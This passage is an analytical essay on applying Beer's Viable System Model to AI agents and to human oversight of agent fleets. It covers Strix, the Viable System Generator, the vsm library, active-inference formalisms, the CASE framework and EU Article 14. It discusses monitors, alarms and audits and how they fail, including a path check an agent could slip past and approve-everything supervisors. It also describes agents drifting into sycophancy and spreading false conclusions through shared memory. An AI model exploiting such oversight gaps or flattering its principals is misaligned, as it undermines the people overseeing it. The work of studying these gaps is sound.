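The check happens after a message is sent, so it can improve the next message but cannot stop that one. It also covers only messages, so the subagent would miss a pointless experiment that Strix ran all night without sending a message about it. Strix can also read the subagent's note and decide that its behaviour was fine.

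Kellogg reports having had "a difficult time developing algedonic signals in Strix" and had not yet tried in Lumen. The post doesn't explain why, but the working notes suggest a reason. They list several candidate pain signals, which must be fast. Ordinary code can easily detect two of them, a failed tool call and a turn that ends with changes not saved in Git. Another is behaviour that contradicts the agent's values, which can only be detected by using a second language model to interpret the first one's output. Beer's alarms are supposed to work without such analysis. In a personal assistant, most events that can be detected that way are trivial, and a serious lapse may look like an ordinary message.

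### What Kellogg did differently afterwards

Most of the parts in the mapping were already in place in December, including the timer, the Git history, the scheduled jobs and the block of values. The win log and the dissonance check are absent from the December description, but Kellogg does not say whether they were added because of the model.

Two changes have a closer link to the VSM. On 3 January, Kellogg suggested building alarms with Claude Code's hooks, programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. The other change was to Lumen, which had been very active but could not be left to work alone. Strix had a strong sense of identity from which values seemed to follow. Lumen did not, so Kellogg gave it explicit values of trust, communication and customer centricity, as Strix's notes from 7 January record. On 9 January, Kellogg wrote that values had been the missing piece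 that made Lumen autonomous. If the VSM prompted the change, as the dates suggest, Lumen had had these values for less than a week when Kellogg wrote this.

Kellogg soon widened the model's scope to cover a programmer and a coding agent together. *The Levels of Agentic Coding* (Kellogg, 2026), posted on 20 January, treats the two as one viable system and uses the VSM as a guide to giving the agent more control without destabilising the pair.

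Kellogg has since released open-strix, a public harness for building similar agents, which had reached version 0.1.44 by June 2026. Its main documentation does not mention the VSM, although many of the harness's features would fit the model. Small scripts called pollers check outside services on a schedule and alert the agent only when something needs action. The agent compares its past predictions with what happened. The harness also logs every tool call, which gives a better basis for an audit than entries the agent chooses to write.

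In January, Kellogg considered System 5 the most important part, but open-strix's documentation now describes self-scheduling as the most important, on the grounds that an agent that cannot create its own work only reacts. The agent's file-writing tools can write to only two folders, but it also has full access to the command line, and the documentation warns users not to treat the restriction as a security boundary. Other agents built on the harness include Verge, which acts as an adversary, and three agents that divide personal, research and office work among themselves.

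Strix was still active in mid-2026. On 17 May it began a series on its own website, Strix Research, covering the classics of cybernetics a chapter a day. The site also lists a strong identity as optional, since Lumen works without one.

Another page on the site, Strix Research's *VSM*, proposes two tests for whether a language model could support a viable agent. The model must be able to choose what to save for later use, and it must keep producing varied output over time. According to the page, each word a model generates depends on the words before it, so a long run becomes increasingly committed to its early choices. The page's remedy is a loop in which the agent finishes a task and writes down what is worth keeping, the harness clears the context, a search retrieves whatever is relevant to the next task, and the model starts again from there. The search is not essential, since agents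 on open-strix open their files instead.

### The Viable System Generator

Unlike Kellogg, Hilbert knew the VSM before working on AI agents. A consultant in Bonn with a doctorate in mathematics, Hilbert had used it for years to diagnose problems in organisations. The Viable System Generator is an experiment to test whether the VSM can serve as the "operating architecture" of an AI agent. Scheduled jobs start the agent, Git stores its state between runs, and Hilbert talks to it through the messaging service Telegram. Strix had the same setup, except for the chat service, before Kellogg knew about the VSM.

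Its System 5 is a prompt file that the agent writes for itself, Hilbert corrects, and a program called integrity_check.py enforces. In podcast notes, the Viable System Generator (2026) contrasts this with the constitution that Anthropic writes for its Claude models, and argues that an identity function must be able to observe and modify itself. The agent's own System 5 is less self-contained than that argument implies, since Hilbert can overrule it.

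The file mainly has to guard against what Hilbert calls the "helpful-agent attractor". Developers train language models to help people, so an agent working alone "has no real reason to do something", Hilbert writes in *Viable Signals*. In a subtler form, the agent becomes too enthusiastic about whatever Hilbert suggests. By about 20 February 2026, the project had caught the problem seven times in 298 cycles, or about once in every 43, not counting any cases that went unnoticed. Strix's dissonance check looks for much the same habit.

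The other functions are easier to recognise in what the agent does than in its code. System 1 produces blog posts, research and a podcast. System 3 reviews recent cycles and makes recommendations, one of which led to the podcast episode on Anthropic's constitution. System 4 scans for developments in AI and governance. Hilbert found that the agent analyses its surroundings well but struggles to turn that analysis into a long-term strategy for itself. Beer wanted System 4 to do both. Hilbert's best example of the agent's initiative is modest, since it only involved adding two files to its website, unprompted, to help search engines find the pages.

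Hilbert also concluded that a more advanced agent needs more regular maintenance cycles, in which it is "busy with itself". The agent went from about 300 cycles to 862 in the eleven days to 3 March, or roughly fifty a day, and passed 1,000 by 9 March.

Cybernetics influenced at least one technical decision. The agent used Mem0, an off-the-shelf memory tool that uses a language model to extract facts from text and link them. The tool had no fixed vocabulary, so it produced 1,812 types of relationship. Hilbert and the agent replaced it with a design that allows eight types of item and fourteen types of relationship. One type of item is a belief, which has a confidence score, and the software checks for contradictions between beliefs.

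The podcast presents this as an application of Ashby's law, on the principle that too much variety is as dangerous as too little. The law sets no upper limit on a regulator's variety, so Beer's advice on reducing variety fits better. If a memory has dozens of ways to record that one person works with another, a search for one of them will miss the rest.

The podcast ran until at least 9 March 2026, and the project has moved to a new website. It is unclear whether the agent still runs.

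### vsm, airb and CogOS

Werner's library, vsm, implements the five functions as software components for building an agent. According to its documentation, an agent is a "capsule" with five parts that exchange messages.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Operations | Runs the tools |
| Coordination | Decides whose turn it is in each conversation |
| Intelligence | Decides what to do next, usually by calling a language model |
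| Governance | Applies rules on safety and spending |
| Identity | Holds the agent's purpose and the rules that must always apply |

An optional sixth part writes every event to a log. The "Intelligence" part contains the language model and answers the user, and here it has little to do with scanning the environment.

The simplest example uses no language model. A user types "echo: hello", and the program turns the line into a message. Intelligence recognises the pattern and requests the echo tool. Operations runs the tool and sends back the result with an identifier that links it to the request. The screen then shows "you said: hello".

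The library's most distinctive feature is recursion. A tool is also a capsule, so it can contain the same five parts and be an agent itself. *Works on My Machine*, Werner's newsletter, gives the example of a file editor with its own intelligence about how to change code safely. This is closer to Beer's recursion than Strix's plain tool calls, which are more like the bakery's oven than one of its crews. But the documentation gives little reason to use recursion, because its sample tools are ordinary functions, such as an echo tool, which has nothing to govern.

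Governance also does less than described. Limits on tokens, time and the use of each tool are listed as future work. One sample tool has a check to stop it reading files outside the agent's working folder, but the check only tests whether the file's path begins with the folder's path. An agent confined to a folder called "app" could therefore read a neighbouring folder called "app-old". Each tool's author also has to remember to include the check. Another example puts "stay in workspace" in the Identity part, but this adds no check.

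Werner built airb, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, on top of the library. At its launch in August 2025 it could read and edit files, which Werner called "the bare minimum of usefulness". Werner hoped to add specialised sub-agents later, along with the ability for airb to write new tools for itself. The library does give an agent read-only tools for inspecting its own structure and source code. Werner (2025) released three versions of vsm between 14 August and 17 September 2025, and had released no more by February 2026.

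CogOS has the weakest visible connection to the model. Its documentation describes it as a software engineering agent "built on the Viable System Model" but doesn't name any of the five systems. Its vocabulary comes from operating systems. Messages arrive on channels, and a program called the executor checks for them every two seconds. If a handler connects the channel to a process, the process starts and can call one of Anthropic's Claude models. Otherwise, nothing happens. A dashboard shows processes, events and past runs. Users can also talk to the agent directly, without the executor.

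A reader could match these parts to Beer's systems, but the documentation doesn't show whether the designers did. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists CogOS among the projects of Softmax, an organisation that also publishes cooperative games for AI agents. As of November 2026, the only release of CogOS was version 0.1.1, from 20 March.

### Design from the model and description afterwards

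The clearest sign that an agent was designed from the model is a component that exists because Beer's list calls for it. In vsm, every agent has a Governance component, although its budgets are unbuilt. Werner's earlier agent, which fixed failing software tests, gave no sign that such a component was missing. The disadvantage of this approach is that an empty component can look finished. Werner acknowledges that the result may be an over-engineered framework for "something that could have been a simple script".

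cybernetic-amcp, the Elixir framework with working limits and empty policy checks, contains a more specific case. As jmanhype found, it starts System 5 first and System 1 last, so that policies are in place before any work begins. It also uses a restart rule under which a crash in one system restarts every system that started after it. A failure in System 5 therefore restarts the whole agent, while a failure in System 1 restarts only System 1. A programmer would be unlikely to choose that order without some theory of which functions depend on which.

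A description made afterwards can still be useful when it exposes a gap, as it may have done with Lumen's values. It is much less informative when all five of the VSM's systems have a match, because any program that runs unattended for weeks needs a schedule, saved state, a spending limit and some way to stop two runs colliding. An observer who knows the VSM will find most of the five systems in such a program.

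In its podcast, the Viable System Generator draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of resemblance. It counts at least seven independent projects that diagnosed a missing System 5 without a shared framework, and takes this as support for Beer. But the agent was already using Beer's categories when it made the comparison, and Kellogg's mapping was one of its examples. A simpler explanation for the similarity between Strix and the Viable System Generator is that both builders had to keep a language model running on a timer when it had no memory between runs.

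## Has the model been given a mathematical form for AI agents?

A program is less likely to meet a mathematical definition by accident than to match a word like "coordination" or "identity". Thompson's 2011 thesis used set theory to define the five systems precisely. The fullest recent attempt, Hallgren's *A Graph-Theoretic and Active Inference Formulation of the Viable System Model* (2026), uses probability. It gives each system a formula from active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act. The paper is four pages long and has no proofs or experiments. A longer, informal essay from the same year explains the definitions and expresses doubts about several of them.

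### Active inference

In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, an agent has a model of how hidden causes in its surroundings produce what it observes. When an observation does not fit the model, the agent can change its beliefs or act so that later observations fit better. *EcoNet* (2025) applies the theory to agents that manage a household's energy and describes the choice of action as a balance between reducing uncertainty and achieving goals.

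Suppose the bakery's bread crew thinks there is a 10% chance that the oven is faulty. A faulty oven makes a loaf come out pale 80% of the time, and a sound one 20% of the time. The next loaf is pale. The crew's model gave this a probability of 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), so its *surprisal*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 1.35. With many possible causes, surprisal is hard to compute. Agents therefore minimise variational free energy, F, which *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) describes as a tractable upper bound on surprisal:

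F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / P(x, y)]

Here y is the observation, x is a possible cause, q(x) is the agent's belief in that cause, and P(x, y) is the model's probability of the cause and the observation together. If the crew still thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault, F is 1.47. If it raises this to 31%, the correct figure by Bayes's rule, F falls to 1.35. That equals the surprisal, so no change of belief can lower F further. But the crew can also adjust the oven to get a brown loaf, which would have a surprisal of only 0.30.

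Goals work the same way. An agent that wants brown loaves has a prior belief that it will see them, so it treats pale ones as surprising and acts to avoid them.

Hallgren defines F correctly but then splits it into two parts that do not add up to it. In one standard split, F is the surprisal plus the distance between the agent's belief and the correct one. In the other, F is the distance between the agent's new belief and its old one, plus a measure of how badly the new belief explains the observation. Hallgren's equation takes one part from each split. With the bread crew's updated belief, the equation gives 1.18, which is below the surprisal, so it is no longer an upper bound on the surprisal. The later definitions do not depend on this mistake.

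### The five definitions

Hallgren represents an organisation as a graph, with agents as points and communication channels as lines, and divides the agents into sub-teams that share no members. In System 1, each sub-team has its own surroundings, observations and model, and minimises its own free energy.

System 2 consists of the channels between sub-teams. For connected teams i and j, it minimises

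KL[qᵢ(xⱼ) ‖ qⱼ(xⱼ)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The formula compares team i's beliefs about team j's situation with team j's own. In Enderle's firm, the coding agent knew that it was rewriting the login software and the operations agent did not, so the divergence would have been large.

System 3 receives only a summary from each team. It fits a model of the whole organisation to these summaries, then makes some courses of action, or policies (π), more likely than others:

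P(πᵢ) ∝ exp(−F₃(πᵢ))

If one policy has a free energy of 1 and the only alternative has 2, System 3 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. These probabilities are less binding than an order, and the formula does not stop the teams from together using more resources than the organisation has.

Hallgren calls the summaries "sufficient statistics", meaning that they leave out nothing relevant, though real reports do leave relevant things out. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a separate theory of agents on six laws of classical cybernetics, none of them Beer's. One of these laws limits how much uncertainty a manager can remove through a narrow channel. If disturbances carry 10 bits of uncertainty and the channel carries 3, at least 7 bits remain in the outcome, however good the manager is.

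System 4 chooses the model of the outside world that past observations make most probable. This would help the bakery understand the supermarket's new ovens, but the formula does not include the bakery itself, so it cannot show what a second oven would do for the business.

System 5 sets the organisation's deepest assumptions and its preferences, written together as λ:

λ* = argmin E[F_global | λ]

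In words, it chooses the settings that give the lowest expected free energy for the whole organisation. Taken literally, this rewards easy goals. The bakery's owners could lower free energy by fixing the oven, or by coming to expect pale loaves. Wang and colleagues avoid this by limiting when the goal can change. A fast loop keeps the goal fixed, and a slow loop revises it only after repeated failures, asking a human if necessary.

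The formula for System 5 also has no separate term for balancing present operations against future needs, although the paper gives System 5 that job. *Value, Variety and Viability* (2011) notes that Beer made this balance his second axiom of management.

### Two crews and one proving room

System 2's formula compares beliefs at a single moment, but oscillation takes place over time. The following example uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

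The bread and pastry crews share a proving room, where dough rises, and both want it at 26°C. Once an hour, each crew reads the thermometer and corrects for the gap, adding 10% to be safe. Wang and colleagues write this basic feedback rule as u = K(r − y), where u is the correction, r is the target, y is the reading and K is the gain, here 1.1. The room starts at 24°C.

| Hour | Both crews correct | Crews take turns | Both make a tenth of the correction |
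|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 26.2 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 26.0 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 25.3 |

In the first hour, each crew adds 2.2 degrees, which would be enough on its own, so the room overshoots to 28.4. Each crew then takes away 2.64 degrees, which leaves the room colder than it was at the start. Either crew working alone would bring the room to 26.0 within two hours, so neither crew's rule is bad in itself.

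Taking turns is a damping rule, like the oven rota. It stops the swings without changing how either crew calculates its correction. Weaker corrections also stop the swings, but the room is still too cold after four hours.

When n crews correct at once, the gap is multiplied by 1 − nK every hour, so it shrinks only if the gain K is below 2/n. If K is 0.6, the gap shrinks with two crews but grows with four. Adding members could make a team of agents unstable in the same way, even if every agent's settings stay the same.

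In the first column, both crews read the same thermometer and always agree on the temperature, so the divergence in Hallgren's formula is zero even while the room's temperature swings out of control. The formula could detect the problem only if each crew's beliefs also included what the other was about to do.

The informal essay acknowledges that the formula ignores timing. It describes a simulation of two teams that see each other's work three weeks late and overcorrect by 5%. Their swings grow 2.7 times when they react to the raw signals, and fade when they react to a smoothed, published schedule. The author used AI to write this part of the essay, which gives the simulation's settings but not its full equations.

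### Could the definitions turn out to be wrong?

Active inference is closely tied to the free energy principle, a broader account of self-organising systems. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) presents the principle as an extension of Ashby's idea that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. The principle is also supposed to define what a system is, using a boundary called a Markov blanket. Once the state of this boundary is known, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside, and vice versa.

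Hallgren's paper starts instead from an organisation already divided into teams. The essay mentions Markov blankets and other ways to find the base agents, but sets the problem aside and assumes that such agents exist. This is a serious gap for AI, because three agents that share a memory and a language model could count as three units or as one. If they are one, System 2 has nothing to coordinate.

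The essay also describes its account as approximate and inspired by Beer's model. Both the paper and the essay leave out System 3* and the algedonic channel without mentioning these large departures from the model. As a result, System 3 has no way to check a team's summary against the team's work.

As they stand, the definitions make no prediction that could fail. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) says that the principle is "not a falsifiable theory" of how things behave. To make a falsifiable claim, a researcher must choose a specific generative model, a full account of how causes produce observations. Hallgren leaves all the models as symbols. Hallgren's boldest claim is that the five systems are a "necessary factorization" of the problem of continuing to exist, but the paper gives no argument that a different set of functions would fail.

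A test would need a measure of free energy for the whole organisation, which the paper uses but never defines. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) shows one way to build such a measure. It simulates many pairs of agents looking for food and tests whether, and how quickly, the free energy of the whole population falls. That free energy depends on the agents' positions. With a similar measure, a researcher could remove System 2 from a simulated organisation and see whether free energy rose.

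Even then, a group does not automatically behave as a single agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets conditions for this, including that each member settles faster than the members affect one another and that the group has a steady state. The two crews that correct every hour meet neither condition.

The essay does contain one testable idea. In another simulation, 64 people work in four teams, grouped into two divisions. Members of a team reach agreement after about 20 units of time, teams in the same division after about 60, and the two divisions after about 600. A researcher could check whether agreement spreads through a real organisation in the same order. But the order comes from having groups within groups, so an organisation with no System 4 or System 5 could show it too.

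### A capable model as System 1

*Pathways to AGI* uses the VSM without mathematics to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper argues that a model that writes good code and plans has the abilities of System 1, and that coordination, control of resources, foresight and a settled identity must also exist somewhere, whether in other software, institutions or human overseers.

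This follows from Beer's definition of a viable system. So does the paper's point that agents can be only partly autonomous, since no centre can direct every step an agent takes and a wholly autonomous agent would no longer belong to the larger system. The paper's conclusion that nested viable systems are the most plausible route to AGI does not follow, because neither viability nor intelligence guarantees the other. A bakery, for example, can survive for decades without being able to prove a theorem.

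The paper also explains familiar faults of language models as weaknesses in Beer's functions.

| Fault | Explanation in *Pathways to AGI* |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Weak or distorted System 5 |
| Hallucination (stating invented facts) | Poor communication between Systems 3 and 4 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in outside text) | Inadequate Systems 2 and 3 |
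| Drift during long tasks | Immature recursion |

Here the Viable System Model supplies little more than vocabulary. Hallucination could just as well be a missing System 3*, since nobody checks the answer against the facts. Prompt injection could be a fault in System 5, if System 5 decides whose instructions to follow. These explanations would require different fixes, and the paper gives no way to choose between them. It includes case studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, but these trace business and research decisions and do not assess each company on the five functions.

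### A factory game as a test

In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, Kant (2025) uses the VSM to argue for a different way of training and testing agents. Factorio is a computer game in which players mine raw materials and build increasingly automated factories. In Kant's mapping, furnaces and assembly machines are System 1, and conveyor belts are System 2. System 3 balances supplies, System 4 plans research and new outposts, and System 5 sets the mission, such as launching a rocket by a certain date. The mapping is loose for System 1, because a furnace, like the bakery's oven, is not itself a viable system.

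The argument relies on the tension between Systems 3 and 4. A factory tuned for one product is efficient but hard to change. Spare capacity makes it more adaptable but costs money. Kant notes that SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults in existing software, does not measure how well an agent manages this tradeoff, because the requirements never change. In Factorio, an evaluator, either a second agent or a person, could change the goals or cause shortages and power failures while the first agent keeps the factory running.

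Kant also gives a condition for viability: at any moment, the system must be able to handle every situation the environment can produce. This adapts Ashby's law to a changing environment. An evaluator can test the condition in a specific case, for example by causing a power failure and seeing whether the factory can handle it.

The proposed measure of success is science per minute, the rate at which a factory makes the items it needs for research. Beginners reach up to about 30, and advanced players 200 to 1,000 or more. On its own, this measure may reward efficiency more than adaptability. Suppose one factory makes 200 a minute but stops completely in a power failure, while another makes 150 and drops to 120. If the power is out 10% of the time, the first averages 180 and the second 147. At 40%, they average 120 and 138, so the ranking depends on how often the evaluator cuts the power.

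Kant uses the VSM to recommend testing agents under changing demands, but engineers could arrive at the same recommendation without Beer. The paper reports no experiment. Such a test would compare agents, and one without the five-part design might perform best. To test Beer's model, researchers would have to put otherwise identical agents, with and without a separate System 4, through the same disruptions.

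## What would the model require of companies and governments that use AI?

A company that runs hundreds of AI agents has to decide which of the agents' actions a person will see, who can stop the agents and who answers for the results. Beer's model assigns these decisions to the metasystem. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for large companies. It uses Beer's model for one of its four layers, in which people oversee agents. Jurgen Appelo and Doug Belshaw, who write about organisations, use the model more broadly to consider what people and machines should each do. For governments, the main source is José Pérez Ríos's work on organisational pathologies.

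### Oversight in the CASE framework

An ordinary program follows a fixed sequence of steps, so a company can test it before release and know roughly what it will do. Telukunta and colleagues argue that such testing fails for agents, which choose their own steps and affect one another through shared memory. They assign a separate discipline to each scale at which agents can go wrong.

| Layer | What it covers | Discipline | Typical failure |
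|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single agent | Control theory | The agent drifts from its task |
| 2 | Agents that interact | Complex adaptive systems | One agent's error spreads to others |
| 3 | People who oversee agents | Cybernetics, mainly Ashby and Beer | People approve actions they cannot follow |
| 4 | The whole fleet | Site reliability engineering, the methods for running large online services | Quality falls and nobody notices |

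In the third layer, a first tier absorbs routine variation automatically, a second tier of AI investigates anomalies, and a person decides only what the software cannot settle. Each handover has a time limit. The person receives a short summary of what the agent was trying to do, how far it strayed and what the software proposes, with a link to the full record. An agent has to wait for approval only before actions with serious consequences.

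A severe alert skips these tiers and goes straight to the accountable executive. This is Beer's algedonic channel, and it is closer to the shop assistant's phone call than ViableOS's version is, because ViableOS alerts a language model before it alerts a human.

Each department also supervises the agents it owns, within limits that the company sets. Telukunta and colleagues base this on Beer's principle of recursion. Otherwise, a central office would have to understand every department's work and would soon become a bottleneck.

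They use an invented incident to show how these arrangements interact. In an IT department with thousands of agents, one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and writes this conclusion into shared memory. Other agents read it, lock accounts and quarantine devices. The people at the top tier then receive thousands of tickets, each of which looks reasonable by itself.

The tiers make this worse because they pass problems up one at a time, when the real problem is their number. An alarm on the rate of lockouts could reach the executive before anyone had worked through the tickets. It needs only a count, which fits Beer's idea of regulation without analysis, but someone must have decided beforehand to count lockouts. Supervision by department also leaves a gap, because if one team owns the agent that made the mistake and another owns the agents that locked the accounts,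 neither sees the whole chain. Layer 2 of CASE covers such links with a register of which agents share which memory.

The framework uses Beer's alarm and recursion but not his five systems, and it has no clear equivalent of System 3*. It calls for signed records of the agents' decisions and for companies to rehearse their emergency stops. But supervisors work from structured summaries, and nobody is assigned to inspect some of the records at random, as the bakery's manager inspects the cold store.

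Layer 4 adds a rule that Beer might have recognised as a bargain between System 3 and an operating unit. The company sets a target for the share of decisions an agent must get right, which implies a budget of permitted errors:

B = (1 − target) × number of decisions

With a target of 99.5% and 20,000 decisions, the budget is 100 errors. The agents keep their freedom or gain more while plenty of the budget remains, and must consult people more often as they use it up. Only errors that someone finds count against the budget, so a weak audit would give the agents more freedom.

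### The supervisor's arithmetic

Telukunta and colleagues give two conditions for adequate oversight, and present them as a way to turn a vague duty into something a company can test. The first uses Shannon's entropy, with A for the agents' behaviour and O for the overseer's responses:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

Every possible overseer satisfies this inequality, although it looks like Ashby's law. The right side is the mutual information of A and O, the amount that either one reveals about the other. It equals H(O) − H(O|A). Since H(O|A) is never negative, the right side never exceeds H(O).

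A supervisor who approves everything meets the condition without overseeing anything. The supervisor only ever gives one response, so H(O) is zero. That response is the same whatever the agents do, so H(A|O) equals H(A) and the right side is also zero.

Ashby's law avoids this problem because it includes the outcome. Suppose a company will accept at most 5 bits of uncertainty in the results, and its agents' behaviour has 30 bits of variety. If Ashby's assumption about the table of outcomes holds, the supervisor needs at least 25 bits of variety, so one who approves everything does not meet the requirement.

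The second condition is the one that could rule out a bad arrangement:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

V is variety, and G is the gain a supervisor gets from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and rules that forward only exceptions. The condition must hold even when the agents are at their most varied.

Suppose ten independent agents can each behave in eight ways, and their supervisor can distinguish 1,024 situations. Together the agents have 8¹⁰ possible combinations of behaviour, or about 1.07 billion. If the company counts variety in states, G must be at least 1,048,576. If it counts variety in bits, the agents have 30 bits and the supervisor has 10, so G must be at least 3.

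The paper does not specify a unit for variety or give a method for measuring G. It states that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely in a working system, and its three studies of public incidents, tools and deployments measure neither quantity. Yet it tells companies to block a deployment if the condition fails. A company whose tools provide a gain of 3 would pass if its auditor counted variety in bits, but would fall short by a factor of about 350,000 if the auditor counted it in states.

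The choice of unit also changes how alarming a growing fleet looks. In each row below, one supervisor can distinguish 1,024 situations.

| Agents | Gain needed, in states | Gain needed, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, with eight behaviours each | About 1 million | 3 |
| Twenty, with eight behaviours each | About 1 quadrillion | 6 |
| Five, with eight behaviours each | 32 | 1.5 |
| Ten, with two behaviours each | 1 | 1 |
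| Ten that always do the same one of eight things | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Telukunta and colleagues warn of a "zero-touch deployment paradox". The easier it is to release new agents, the sooner a company has more of them than it can oversee. They advise funding better oversight in the same budget as faster deployment, which is sensible whether the required gain in oversight is measured in bits or in states. But when the fleet doubles from ten to twenty agents, that gain doubles in bits and grows about a billion times in states, which no tool could match.

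The third row suggests why supervision by department is attractive. Two supervisors with five agents each need a gain of only 32, counted in states. The figure is this low because they ignore every combination of behaviour that crosses the boundary between their teams. The false report of a stolen password did its damage across that boundary.

Restricting the agents works even better. If each agent has two possible behaviours instead of eight, ten agents have the same variety as the supervisor, and the company needs no extra tools. Layer 1 of CASE includes such a restriction by giving each agent access only to the tools it needs.

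The last row shows that meeting the formula's condition doesn't necessarily make agents safer. Ten agents that always act alike have very little variety, so they are easier to follow and the condition is easy to meet. But if they all run on the same model, they may make the same mistake at once, a danger that CASE itself describes in Layer 2.

All these figures depend on what counts as one behaviour. Sending an email could count as one behaviour, or each possible email could count as a separate one. In Ashby's theory, the observer makes that choice and should distinguish only the cases that need different responses. A supervisor may need to distinguish only a few. A more useful test might be to give the supervisor a day's worth of realistic alerts, including some planted faults, and count how many faults the supervisor misses.

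CASE ends with a maturity score. Assessors give each layer a mark from 0 to 1, and the overall score is 60% of the lowest mark plus 40% of the average. A company with marks of 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 averages 0.56 but scores only 0.375 because of its low mark for control of interacting agents. Strength in one layer can still partly make up for weakness in another, although Telukunta and colleagues call the score non-compensatory. A company with no human oversight and perfect marks elsewhere scores 0.30, enough for the second of five levels, "Controlled". Telukunta and colleagues also discuss a stricter version that multiplies the marks. It would give that company zero, which fits better with Beer's claim that every function is necessary.

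### What Article 14 asks for, and when

Telukunta and colleagues offer their second condition as a test of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. They say this duty becomes enforceable in August 2026, which was the original date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had already postponed it when their paper appeared on 12 August.

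Under the amended law, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The article applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

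The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people assigned to a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. They must also be free to disregard or reverse a result, and able to stop the system safely. Providers must build the system to make all this possible, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to take.

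Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no general limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Its closest equivalent to a staffing rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, however many matches the system produces. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration and border control.

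The argument from variety is useful here, even without a unit for measuring it. One person in charge of ten agents could be unable to follow them all, even if each agent had a clear display and a working stop button. A regulator might well decide that such oversight was not effective. But Telukunta and colleagues go further than the law when they write that a company without a variety budget cannot demonstrate effective oversight. A company could also satisfy their formula without having any way to stop an agent.

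Other evidence they recommend to auditors is easier to check. It includes the definitions of alerts sent to executives, supervisors' training records, and the times recorded in emergency-stop drills. An auditor can compare these with the abilities in Article 14 without deciding how to count variety.

### Which jobs go to people and which to machines

CASE assumes that agents do the work and people oversee them. Appelo's *The Ultimate Framework Makes a Comeback* leaves that division for each organisation to decide. Appelo, a former chief information officer who wrote *Management 3.0*, renames Beer's five systems agency, harmony, economy, strategy and identity, and draws them roughly like a dartboard, with identity in the centre, so that nobody mistakes them for ranks.

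Belshaw is more definite about what machines should not do. Belshaw and Tom are the two directors of FIELD STATION, the small company in North East England whose VSM diagram has an alarm line to the identity function. Belshaw posted the plan in August 2026, while Tom was on holiday, so it is one director's view of the company.

| Function | Machines in Appelo's examples | What Belshaw would use AI for | What Belshaw wants to avoid |
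|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | An agent refunds a customer | Drafting, building, analysis | Plausible work that nobody can properly inspect |
| System 2 | Agents share a protocol so that they do not collide | Sorting work, handovers, consistency checks | A wrong assumption built into every workflow |
| Systems 3 and 3* | Agents work within budgets and rate limits | Financial scenarios, comparing reports with raw evidence | Taking dashboards and summaries for reality |
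| System 4 | Agents scan social media for trends | Collecting and comparing signals | Taking generated possibilities for evidence |
| System 5 | Agents follow values written in their prompts | Challenging the directors' decisions | Handing over policy, moral judgement or accountability |

In Appelo's examples for Systems 3 and 5, the agents are subject to rules, but Appelo does not say that a person must write the rules. Appelo asks clients how their people, teams and agents are spread across the five functions, and what evidence they have that the arrangement works.

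The simplified model leaves out System 3* and the alarm channel "for now". Appelo thinks a customer service agent who needs permission from head office to compensate anyone is an agent in name only. That is a good argument for letting an AI agent issue refunds by itself. But if it starts refunding people who never bought anything, a budget will only cap the loss. To find the cause, somebody has to look at the refunds themselves, which is the job of System 3*.

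Belshaw keeps both the audit and the alarm. For the audit, the directors would read customers' raw feedback before either of them had written it up, and check the accounts once a month instead of relying on a figure that one of them quotes. The alarm is a veto that lets either director stop work over a serious concern about ethics, safety, privacy, reputation or capacity. Both must agree before work restarts. Belshaw first thought that such a small firm hardly needed an alarm, then decided that it mattered more in a small firm because there are no managers in between to notice trouble. Under the plan as described, only the directors can use the veto, so an AI agent or a customer would have to persuade one of them first.

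People also run System 3. The directors would take three-month turns as "steward", keeping track of commitments and money and assigning working days within a budget that both had agreed. Belshaw judges any use of AI by whether it helps them notice, coordinate or decide while leaving them able to understand the result and take responsibility for it.

ViableOS requires the auditor to use a model from a different company. Belshaw's corresponding rule is stricter because it also forbids the auditor from using the same instructions as the work it checks. If a shared instruction file says that last year's prices are correct, a second model that reads the file will probably accept them too.

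*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) proposes a larger role for AI in management. Universities would use generative AI in System 3 to help judge the quality of their own research, and leave coordination (System 2) and policy (System 5) to people. The paper calls this a "functional substitution" in one sentence and says that the AI "supplements" oversight in another. The AI would supplement a review panel that reads its scores alongside the articles, but it would replace a panel that reads only the scores, even if people still write the policy.

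Tools that help managers coordinate can also help them watch their staff. In *Introducing RACK*, Belshaw describes how this can happen in a few meetings. Somebody asks whether the AI can flag departures from the guidelines, flagging becomes compulsory, and soon there is a report on who did not comply. Belshaw would rather use AI to give frontline staff more capacity. A caseworker who can summarise and cross-check files in seconds has less need to pass unusual cases upwards.

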